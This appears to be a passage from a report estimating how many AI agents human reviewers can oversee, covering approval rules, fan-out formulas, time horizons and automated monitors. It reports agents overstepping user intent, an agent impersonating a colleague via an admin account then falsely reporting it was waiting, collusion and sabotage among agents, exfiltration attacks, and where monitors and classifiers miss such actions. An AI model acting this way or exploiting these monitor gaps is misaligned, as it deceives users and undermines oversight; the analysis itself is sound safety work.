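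These results depend heavily on the 0.8%. Waghmare and Sufi grade each tool call by whether the person responsible could undo it, and require approval unless that person could restore the earlier situation exactly. When they replayed harmless runs, this rule and a precaution against leaks would together have stopped 21.7% of calls (1,904 of 8,761).

| Actions that people check | Share of all actions | Reviewers for 33 million agents | Reviewers for 171 million agents |
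|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, as Anthropic estimated | 0.8% | 2.2 million | 11.5 million |
| Any that Waghmare and Sufi's rule would stop | 21.7% | 60 million | 312 million |

The two percentages differ in what they count and in the kinds of work they cover. The stricter rule includes actions whose effects someone could mostly repair, such as a purchase that the shop will refund. Anthropic's sample leans towards software engineering, where agents edit the same files over and over, whereas an agent that answers customers' emails does something irreversible every time it replies. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, long coding jobs counted for more than short ones, which probably lowered the irreversible share.

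As agents spread from programming into sales, finance and customer service, the share of actions that are irreversible will probably rise above 0.8%. If it reached 5%, the smaller fleet alone would need about 14 million reviewers.

An organisation could reduce the number of actions people have to examine by leaving out irreversible ones that could do little harm. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but when Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of different kinds of agent work from 1 to 10, automatic reminders averaged only 1.7. Showing users patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8.

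Sorting tools is much less work than sorting actions because an organisation has to judge each tool only once. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts 177,000 tools that developers have published for agents. It distinguishes tools that only observe or reason from those that act, and treats tools that manage bank accounts or workspace permissions as high-stakes. At ten minutes per tool, 740 people could classify all of them in a week.

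But the most heavily used tools can do almost anything. More than a third of the calls that Richards and colleagues collected were shell commands, which can list a folder's contents or erase a company's backups. The person or program sorting these calls must read the command itself.

Even careful grading leaves many disagreements. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own grades for 481 tools with the labels that the tools' makers supply, and 118 differed. Agents would have needed approval to use 20 of the tools under the researchers' grades only, and another 41 under the makers' labels only. Sufi later reviewed 148 of the grades, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and raised 67 and lowered six. Many of the differences came from judgments about who could carry out a repair or who might already have seen the result.

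An action can also become dangerous because of what came before it. Visiting a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has just read confidential files could leak them through the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi therefore added a rule that treats any call that could send data out as irreversible once the session has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested it on 29 runs in which an attack succeeded and they could identify the action responsible:

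| Calls that need approval | Attacks stopped for approval, out of 29 | Approvals in the harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity calls only | 9 | 1,087 |
| All calls that write something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Calls graded by reversibility and by what the session has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule caught 11 more attacks than the second and required only nine more approvals. It caught those 11 only because web visits were treated as possible leaks, and the runs all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the perfect score would probably not hold in wider use. Still, the result is a good reason to choose actions for review by their place in a session as well as by how dangerous each looks on its own. A person would still have to refuse the harmful action when asked to approve it.

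In the same replay, the researchers simulated making more actions reversible by saving a copy of a file before an agent added to it, so that someone could restore the original later. This removed only one of the 1,904 approvals in the harmless runs, because so few of the calls changed private files. A company whose agents mostly edit files would gain much more.

Restoring an earlier copy can also cause damage. In one of the database tests, removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row added to that table later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing the two states would have suggested that the repair had succeeded.

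### How many agents a review requirement allows

Reid and colleagues include oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the dangers of systems with many agents. To prevent it, a regulator or company could decide what share of actions people must examine and work out how many agents that allows:

agents = (reviewer-hours × actions checked per hour) ÷ (required share × hours each runs × actions per agent-hour)

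With the original assumptions, one reviewer can check 2,400 actions a week and one agent takes 20,160, so examining every action would require 8.4 reviewers per agent.

| Requirement | Agents per reviewer | Agents for one million reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 0.12 | 119,000 |
| Check the 21.7% that Waghmare and Sufi's rule would stop | 0.55 | 548,000 |
| Check a random 1% | 12 | 11.9 million |
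| Check the irreversible 0.8% | 15 | 14.9 million |
| Check a random 0.1% | 119 | 119 million |

The third and fourth rows allow similar numbers of agents but offer very different protection. Reviewers who checked a random 1% of actions would see about one in a hundred irreversible ones, while those who checked only the irreversible 0.8% would see all of them but learn nothing about faults in ordinary work. A company with one reviewer for every 12 agents could check every irreversible action and use the remaining fifth or so of its review capacity for random checks.

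The numbers of agents in the table would all be about 23% lower at the 155 actions an hour that Zhu and colleagues measured, and about 74% higher at the Copilot average of 69.

Limiting how often agents act would have the same effect as limiting how many run. The million reviewers could approve every action of 33 million agents if each agent acted only once every 2.3 hours. That pace would be useless for most coding but tolerable for an agent that reorders office supplies.

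Anthropic opposes rules that require people to approve every action, because it says they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather test whether people can monitor agents effectively and step in. The company has an interest in selling more agents, but the first row of the table supports its objection, since full review would allow only 4% of the three million agents that were probably running in early 2026. However, Anthropic's test gives a regulator nothing to count. A middle option is to require people to check every irreversible action. An inspector could verify compliance from a company's logs if everyone agreed on which actions were irreversible.

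### Air traffic control as a precedent

Air traffic control already limits the number of machines operating at once to what people can supervise. Planners divide the sky into sectors and estimate how many aircraft each sector's controllers can handle, commonly about ten to twenty. Traffic managers hold aircraft on the ground at their departure airports when they expect more flights than a sector or an airport can take. Capacity also falls when controllers are absent. During the government shutdown of November 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports because of staff shortages.

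Air traffic controllers review only some of a flight crew's actions. The crew can adjust the flaps or switch on the seat belt signs without asking, but needs clearance to take off or land. Controllers focus on high-stakes actions and also limit how many aircraft they handle at once. Passengers accept the resulting delays because they understand that the alternative is more dangerous.

For a company that runs its own agents, the comparison works fairly well. It can hold new agents back when its reviewers are busy and release them when the queue shortens. Demand for agents also follows a daily cycle, as air travel does. Liu and colleagues found that daytime Copilot activity reached four to five times its baseline and fell substantially overnight. A company could postpone less urgent work until the evening if it had reviewers on duty then.

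The comparison is much weaker for the world as a whole. An airliner cannot take off unnoticed, but anyone with access to a model can start an agent, and many organisations don't know how many agents they have. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet, where no central authority exists. In the last case, nobody has the authority to stop an agent from starting. A country that imposed a limit could also lose the work to data centres abroad, whereas an airline flying to Chicago has to deal with American controllers.

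Controllers also have an easier judgment to make. Their displays show each aircraft's position and altitude, and fixed standards specify how far apart aircraft must stay. A reviewer may have to judge a database command and then a letter to a customer, with no comparable standard for either.

Finally, holding aircraft on the ground works because the rush ends. Flights delayed in the afternoon can usually leave by night, and air traffic typically grows by only a few percent a year. If demand for agents grew 4.6-fold a year and the number of reviewers did not, the queue would never clear. The authority would have to turn away most of the agents people wanted to run, and more of them every month. No air traffic authority has had to do that to airlines in normal times.

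## How longer tasks change the number of agents one person can supervise

One person may be able to supervise more agents when tasks are longer, because each agent needs attention less often. An air traffic controller can similarly handle ten or twenty aircraft because each one needs attention only now and then. But a longer task also leaves more work to check when the agent stops, which can cancel the gain.

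Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise at once the fan-out. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich proposed a simple formula for it:

fan-out = (time a machine works alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

The added one is the machine that has the person's attention while the others work alone. If the example company's 200 agents each take 100 actions an hour while working alone, and none while a person attends to them, the formula gives:

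| Time alone | Attention each time | Fan-out | Supervisors for 200 agents | Attention per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 | 100 | 36 seconds |
| 8 hours | 30 minutes | 17 | 12 | 2.3 seconds |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 3 | 67 | 18 seconds |

At that rate of work, the fan-out determines how much attention each action gets:

seconds per action = 36 ÷ (fan-out − 1)

Fan-out can therefore rise only if each action gets less attention or the agents act less often. If the company moved from the first row to the second, each supervisor would handle more than eight times as many agents, but each action would get 94% less attention.

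Whether 2.3 seconds per action is enough depends on the work. If an agent spends eight hours fixing a program and the supervisor can test the result in half an hour, the supervisor may not need to review most of the 800 actions. If the agent spends those hours emailing customers, the supervisor can read only a few of the emails in half an hour.

### Agents that wait for a person

With 17 agents, the formula leaves the supervisor no slack, so it works only if the agents stop one after another. Real agents sometimes stop at the same time. Suppose 17 agents each work alone for an average of eight hours and then need an average of 30 minutes of attention, with both times varying at random (following an exponential distribution). An agent that stopped would wait an average of about 84 minutes for the supervisor, even though the supervisor would be idle 14% of the time. With ten agents, the average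 wait would be 26 minutes.

Cummings and colleagues, who study how people supervise drones, added waiting to the formula:

fan-out = time alone ÷ (attention + waiting) + 1

This reduces the fan-out in the example from 17 to about 10. Cummings and Mitchell found in 2008 that including waiting time in the estimate cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67% in simulations, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening and could take some time to notice that a drone needed help.

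Long runs probably make this worse. A supervisor who returns to an agent after five minutes still remembers the task, but one who returns after eight hours and 16 other agents has to work out what the agent was doing before judging whether it did the task well. The formula should include that time too.

Agents can shorten the queue of questions by answering some themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. An agent can keep looking for a missing fact after asking the person for it, but searching takes time from its other work, whereas the person can prepare an answer while the agent works. In the simplest case, only the person can supply the answers and the agents have nothing else to do. The person should then answer the questions with the greatest weight first, an old rule from factory scheduling.

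When agents ask fewer questions, the supervisor also has fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding. An agent that looks up which customer "Smith" refers to instead of asking may pick the wrong Smith, and the supervisor will not hear about it.

### How long agents can work alone

The best-known measure of the tasks that agents can handle is the time horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). METR measured task length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then had models attempt the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

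In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers by November 2026. These horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If the time agents could work alone grew at that rate, and each intervention still took 30 minutes, a fan-out of 17 would become 161 within a year.

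METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is by the time a person would need to do it. It does not measure how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent that worked four times as fast would finish a 27-hour task in under seven hours, and the supervisor would then have to check work that would have taken a person 27 hours.

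A 50% success rate is also too low for most unsupervised work. If a model is equally likely to fail at any point in a task and has a 27-hour horizon, its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is 2^(−*t*/27). The longest task a supervisor could give it would then depend on how many failures were acceptable:

| Acceptable failures | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 27 hours |
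| 1 in 5 | 8.7 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 2 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 23 minutes |

Real failures are less evenly spread across tasks. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who learned which tasks the model does reliably could leave it alone with those for much longer than the table suggests.

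The trend in time horizons seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's human times were consistently wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

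The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AIs can do doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the AIs. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

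A bigger doubt is whether results on test tasks carry over to ordinary work. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When a task has no checkable answer, agents can work alone for less time and people need longer to check the result, both of which reduce the number of agents one person can supervise.

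In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's tests with those measured on internal work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest model available on 1 September, the METR-based estimate was 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's.

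If an agent did a 12-minute task in four minutes and someone needed five minutes to check it, the fan-out would be 1.8, so one person could not quite keep up with two agents. The gap may be smaller than Naam's figures suggest. Naam inferred the METR side of the gap from a general index of benchmark scores, and some of the tasks people gave the agents at work may have been impossible for anyone. But even a tenth of the gap would matter a lot to a company deciding how many supervisors to hire.

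### How long people leave agents alone

In early 2026, people left agents alone for much less time than the tests suggested they could. Anthropic found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. If a user also took 45 seconds to read the result and write the next request, they could supervise two agents at once.

The longest runs were growing, however. The 99.9th percentile of run length, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If each 45-minute run needed five minutes of attention afterward, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise, would be ten. The percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, when many new users were joining.

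Anthropic contrasted these runs with METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours. It warned that the two measures aren't directly comparable, but concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. That is plausible because the longest runs grew steadily and did not jump when new models came out. People may also have had good reasons to keep runs short, such as wanting to see a first attempt before deciding what to ask for next.

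Experienced users interrupted Claude more often than new users did. Among Anthropic staff, however, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude seems to have needed less attention from these users because it had improved.

Fewer interventions don't always mean better agents. Among tool calls from Anthropic's business customers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on the most complex. People were least likely to be involved in the work that would be hardest to check afterwards. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

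Much of the attention that supervisors give agents also goes to directing them rather than checking their actions. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of the time to get approval before acting. People interrupted it most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A supervisor who spends 30 minutes on an agent may spend most of that time telling it what to do next, which leaves less than 2.3 seconds to check each action.

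### How checking time grows with the task

The fan-out formula depends as much on attention as on time alone. Suppose that agents now work alone for eight hours and need 30 minutes of attention, and that a year from now they work alone for 80 hours:

| Attention needed after 80 hours | Growth in attention | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | none | 161 |
| 1 hour | 2-fold | 81 |
| 5 hours | 10-fold | 17 |
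| 10 hours | 20-fold | 9 |

If the number of agents grew 4.6-fold in that year, in line with the world's capacity to run them, the same supervisors could keep up only if each oversaw about 78 agents. The time spent checking each run could at most double, even though runs would be ten times as long. Each action would get less than half a second of attention, down from 2.3 seconds.

No published study seems to have timed people checking agent runs of increasing length. How checking time grows probably depends on what the supervisor has to check. A long task may need hardly more human time than a short one if a program can test the result, as with a computer-checked proof. But if someone has to read the whole record, checking time grows in proportion to the length of the record.

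Checking can take longer still when later steps depend on earlier ones. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them separately. Many people could also check them separately, or check a sample. In a single long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals problems that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand, so a reviewer who joins at hour 70 may have to go back to the work from hour three.

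Even automatically scored tests take human time. When METR measures a model's time horizon, it runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Programs and people flag runs in which the model may have earned its score without doing the task, and several reviewers then check them. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of broken equipment and faulty tasks.

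### Errors that start early

A supervisor who looks only at the end of a long run may find that most of it was wasted. Wang and colleagues had Claude trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error that led to the failure entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and its effect became visible a median of 67% of the run later. If the same proportions held for an eight-hour run, the agent would go wrong after about an hour and a half and then work for more than five hours before anyone could see the failure.

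In one run from another study, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes, and the agent never restored the account's name.

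The fan-out formula would count those 22 minutes as time alone, although the agent spent most of them waiting for an answer that would never come. A long run can indicate failure as well as ability. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task that needs 20 operations into one that takes 80.

Supervisors may be able to check long runs faster by reading only the actions that change something outside the agent. Of the agent's 98 actions in the same example, only the account change and the message did so. A supervisor who read just those two could have found the problem in a minute, near the start of the run.

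In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem, but the agents' response never removed it. People checking the runs would therefore often have had evidence to find, although Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed that reviewers can look directly at evidence of a defect without recognising it.

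Returning the agent to an earlier state would alone have fixed only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A supervisor who finds an early error must therefore often correct the plan, which takes longer than restarting the agent.

These runs were mostly short, with a median of 33 steps in one group and nine in the other, so the same percentages may not hold for work lasting days. The researchers also relied on an AI model to find where each error began. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had labeled, the model put the error earlier than the step they had marked as decisive. But the researchers cite another study of 1,794 coding runs that also found that the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

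Supervisors have good reason to spread their attention over a run. Three ten-minute checks take the same 30 minutes as one check at the end, so the formula gives the same fan-out. If an agent made an error an hour and a half into an eight-hour run, it would lose half an hour of work if the supervisor caught the error at two hours, and six and a half hours if the supervisor caught it at the end. However, the supervisor would have to switch between agents three times as often and recall the task each time.

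### Robots and robotaxis

Experiments with robots show how much the ratio depends on what the person looks at. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes tests by Olsen and Wood in which people assigned goals to simulated search robots. The benefit of adding more began to level off at about eight robots. Olsen and Wood expected the limit to vary with the task, and the 2014 paper reports no such limit for some tasks.

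At the final of an underground exploration contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one person supervised four robots for 60 minutes. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that the supervisor took direct control only to launch the robots and for five later interventions, or about one per 48 robot-minutes. Counting only interventions could overstate how many robots one person can supervise, because the supervisor was also busy for the rest of the hour. The supervisor watched live video from two of the robots, reviewed the robots' reports of objects they had found, passed those reports to DARPA, and near the end searched stored images for anything the robots had missed.

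*Reverse to Advance* calculates how busy one person would be with ten robots that learn manual tasks. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a single robot ran and how much of a person's time it needed. The fan-out column applies Olsen and Goodrich's formula to those times and rounds down:

| Robot's task | Running time | Intervention time | Fan-out | Operator's load with ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
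| Disk | 2,472 seconds | 21 seconds | 118 | 8.5% |
| Mouse | 1,909 seconds | 45 seconds | 43 | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 seconds | 42 seconds | 33 | 30.8% |
| Brush | 1,030 seconds | 23 seconds | 45 | 22.3% |

Nobody tested these figures by running ten robots at once, and the paper warns that averages don't show how many robots might need help at the same time or how long they would wait. The times in the table also don't include checking robots that seemed to be doing well, because the operator's job was to rescue robots that needed help.

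At field exercises for another DARPA programme, one person commanded a much larger group, a swarm of about 100 drones and ground robots. The commander chose and adjusted ready-made plays, such as surrounding a building, but did not steer individual robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the commander's workload and found that it often crossed the threshold for overload, although the commander still completed the missions. The commander followed the progress of groups, so the 100 robots may have amounted to only a handful of things to watch.

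Waymo, which runs a commercial robotaxi service, told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Not every car is on the road at once, so each assistant covers fewer running cars than that. With 43 running cars, an assistant could give each one an average of at most 1.4 minutes an hour.

The assistants respond when a car requests help, for instance because something is blocking the road. They see what the car's cameras see and answer its question, while the car continues to drive itself. They don't check the many decisions a car makes without requesting help. The arrangement therefore relies on the car detecting when it needs help and being able to stop safely while it waits. Agents don't always detect their own mistakes, and an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new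 database may not be able to stop safely.

### Teams of agents under one researcher

One person can supervise many more agents when people don't have to read the agents' work, as in Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two projects to write a proof that a computer could check. In the first, which Anthropic published in September, one researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days, and the agents wrote 13 million lines of code. At 300 lines an hour, a person would need more than 43,000 hours to read it all.

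The researcher could therefore have read only a tiny part of it, and mainly gave direction. A program checked the proof, and the Prove2Me platform tracked which statements still needed proving. Early attempts without the platform had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Better record-keeping, along with better models, let one person direct so many agents.

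In the second project, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. One agent assigned work to the other 999. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed every action. The agents worked in isolated environments with no internet access.

The fan-out formula can't be used here because it would divide by an intervention time of zero. Before the run, people gave the agents 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence outline of the approach and 47 smaller results from the first project. If that preparation had taken 200 hours, for example, each human hour would have supported about 144 agent-hours.

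Martin calls the project a toy experiment, and its agents had an unusually clear goal that was already known to be achievable. People sometimes had to step in mainly because of hardware limits rather than the agents themselves. When Anthropic tried running teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

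Teams also violate the formula's assumption that each agent is a separate machine. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, and warns that quirks harmless in one agent might compound in a group. A supervisor who checked each of 1,000 agents separately could miss a problem that arose between them, and 1,000 agents can form 499,500 pairs. Reid and colleagues likewise say that activity in such systems compounds with the number of agents. A lead agent gives people one place to look, but they then see the team only through the lead's reports.

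### Forecasts of agents per employee

Some executives expect much higher ratios than these. In October 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he hoped the company would one day have 50,000 employees and 100 million AI assistants, or 2,000 for each employee. Huang gave no date, and Nvidia sells the chips that the assistants would run on. By comparison, OpenAI's research organisation was running roughly one agent around the clock for each person at work in August 2026.

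If one employee supervised 2,000 agents and gave each one 30 minutes of attention at a time, each agent would run alone for about 1,000 hours, or six weeks nonstop, between checks. At 100 actions an hour, each check would cover about 100,000 actions.

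## How far automated reviewers can stand in for people

No person could read 100,000 actions at each check, but an automated reviewer could. A typical arrangement has four steps:

1. An agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder.
2. Fixed rules let plainly harmless actions run, such as reading a file.
3. The automated reviewer reads each remaining action and either lets it run or flags it. In some systems a flag also blocks the action.
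4. People examine the flagged actions and decide what to do.

The reviewer runs on the same kinds of chips as the agents, so the number of actions it can check grows with compute. If checking an agent took a tenth as much compute as running it, chips that could run 33 million unchecked agents could run 30 million checked ones. The human work depends on the number of flags:

reviewer-hours = actions × share flagged × hours per flag

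Automated review can greatly reduce the human work per action. But if the share of actions flagged for human review stays the same, doubling the number of agents still doubles the work for people.

### How many flags people can handle

The smaller fleet in the earlier estimate, 33 million agents, would take 665 billion actions a week. If an automated reviewer flagged 0.1% of harmless actions, it would raise 665 million false alarms. A person who spends ten minutes on each flag gets through 240 in a 40-hour week, so a million people could handle 240 million, or 36% of them. They could keep up only if the false alarm rate fell to 0.036%, about one harmless action in 2,800.

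| Actions a week | Time per flag | Highest false alarm rate a million people could handle |
|---|---|---|
| 665 billion | 1 minute | 0.36% |
| 665 billion | 10 minutes | 0.036% |
| 665 billion | 1 hour | 0.006% |
| 3.4 trillion (171 million agents) | 10 minutes | 0.007% |
| 3.1 trillion (665 billion after a year of 4.6-fold growth) | 10 minutes | 0.008% |

The last row means that the false alarm rate would have to fall 4.6-fold a year just to keep the human workload steady.

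Even if people could handle the number of flags, most would be false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100,000 actions is harmful, or 6.65 million a week, and the automated reviewer catches 89% of them. About 5.9 million of the 240 million flags, or one in 41, would then be correct. People would approve nearly 98% of the flagged actions, much as Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts.

People could undo much of the benefit by approving harmful actions that the automated reviewer has flagged. If they refused only 13.6% of the harmful actions that reached them, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the two stages together would stop 12% of all harmful actions. If they refused 66%, as players of the browser game did, the two stages would stop 59%. Someone with ten minutes and a stated reason for the flag would probably do better than a tester clicking through a prompt, but there seems to be no published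 measurement of how much better. An organisation can also let most blocks stand without asking anyone, though this obstructs some harmless work.

### What fewer false alarms cost

Reducing an automated reviewer's false alarms can make it miss more of the actions it should block, as happened with the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode. Its first stage answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, a second stage rereads the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff's agents and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second stage cut false alarms by 95% but more than doubled the misses.

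The table applies those rates to 665 billion actions a week, still assuming that 1 in 100,000 is harmful and each flag takes ten minutes:

| Stages used | False alarm rate | Miss rate | People needed | Harmful actions missed a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 235 million | 440,000 |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 11 million | 1.1 million |

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in a test of only 52 actions, so the true rate could be quite different. Auto mode also doesn't need 11 million people, because blocked actions go back to Claude and a false alarm usually means only one more attempt.

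In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stronger model might judge such cases better, but neither it nor a hired reviewer can tell what the user permitted if the user never made that clear. Flags of this kind should go to the user, which limits how far an organisation can pool its reviewers.

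On difficult cases the trade-off can be much worse. In Turan's set of 125 deliberately hard actions, the automated guard could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly every safe one. A stronger model did slightly better. Ordinary work contains far more easy cases, so these results are a poor guide to the average false alarm rate, but they suggest that a reviewer that does well on average could still be nearly useless on the actions where people most want help.

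How many false alarms are worth tolerating depends on what a catch saves. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of a comment from OpenAI's automated code reviewer:

value = (chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a real fault would take two hours to repair later, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 12% chance of being right. If only one comment in 41 is right, it has to save about ten hours to make up for the time spent on all 41. Preventing a database deletion could easily save that much time, but fixing a badly named file probably wouldn't.

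### Reviewers already at work

OpenAI runs at least three kinds of automated review. The first comments on proposed code changes before they become part of a program. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which approves or denies actions that would take a coding agent outside its sandbox. The third monitors the sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents, including their reasoning, for signs of misalignment and sends serious cases to people.

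| System | What it checks | What it flags | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Tool calls that fixed rules don't clear | 0.4% of harmless calls | 83% of 52 real cases of overstepping |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Actions that leave the sandbox, about 7% of the total | About 1% of those it checks | 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping |
| OpenAI's code reviewer | Every change to OpenAI's internal code | 36% of changes written entirely by Codex | A large share of known serious faults |
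| OpenAI's internal monitor | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | No rate to compare | Everything employees had reported themselves |

The percentages come from different tests, so they can't rank the systems.

Auto-review comes closest to the flag rate that a million people could handle. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three. At three stops per 10,000 actions, the smaller fleet would stop to ask a person 200 million times a week, within the 240 million that a million people could handle. The larger fleet would stop about a billion times a week, and handling those stops would take 4.3 million people.

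Much of that saving comes from the sandbox. An agent that answers customers' emails or pays invoices does most of its important work outside any sandbox. If every action in the smaller fleet crossed the sandbox boundary and the same share of crossings needed a person, it would take 11.5 million people to handle the 2.8 billion responses needed each week.

OpenAI's internal monitor covers 99.9% of traffic, but people can take up to 30 minutes to review its more serious flags. In that time, an agent taking 120 actions an hour could take 60 more. The monitor is therefore better suited to discovering patterns of misbehaviour than to preventing a single harmful action. Matching its flags against employees' reports is a fairly easy test, because employees may have missed the same misbehaviour the monitor did. The 0.1% of traffic it doesn't cover comes mainly from unusual or local setups, so it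 may not resemble the rest.

Checking flags takes people longer in code review. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of the automated reviewer's comments on Codex's changes and 53% of those on changes written by people. The other comments were not necessarily wrong, since an author may put off a fix or decide that it isn't worth making. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) recalls several comments that seemed mistaken but proved right after an hour of investigation. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade the comments also found it hard to judge code they weren't responsible for. A company that measures false alarms by asking busy people whether a flag was useful will therefore count some correct flags as false alarms.

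Trębacz also says that some developers have begun to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe. OpenAI has seen fewer accepted changes that later need bug fixes, though better coding models could explain some of the improvement.

Long records may make false alarms more common. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by AI overseers on compliance tasks in which the evidence of any error was always visible. Detailed accounts of how the work was done did not make the overseers miss errors, but did make some of them confidently reject correct work. Anthropic's classifier avoids some of this problem because it sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic found that adding Claude's own messages and the tools' results made it worse at spotting overstepping.

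### What automated review costs in compute

The published figures are vague, but they suggest that checking can take much less compute than acting. Anthropic says its classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and in August 2026 it stopped charging most subscribers for them. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second and takes 120 actions an hour writes 1,500 tokens per action, while the classifier's first stage writes one token. Most of the classifier's compute therefore goes to reading, and the second stage can reuse nearly all of what the first stage has processed.

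Trębacz and colleagues found that an automated code reviewer could catch a large share of known serious faults while using a small fraction of the tokens spent writing the code. Finding a fault may take only a few well-chosen checks, whereas writing a correct change often requires a broad search. But when they reduced the reviewer's budget, its performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. The test included only faults that someone had already identified, so it couldn't show how much extra compute would help find unnoticed ones.

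### How to find out what the reviewer misses

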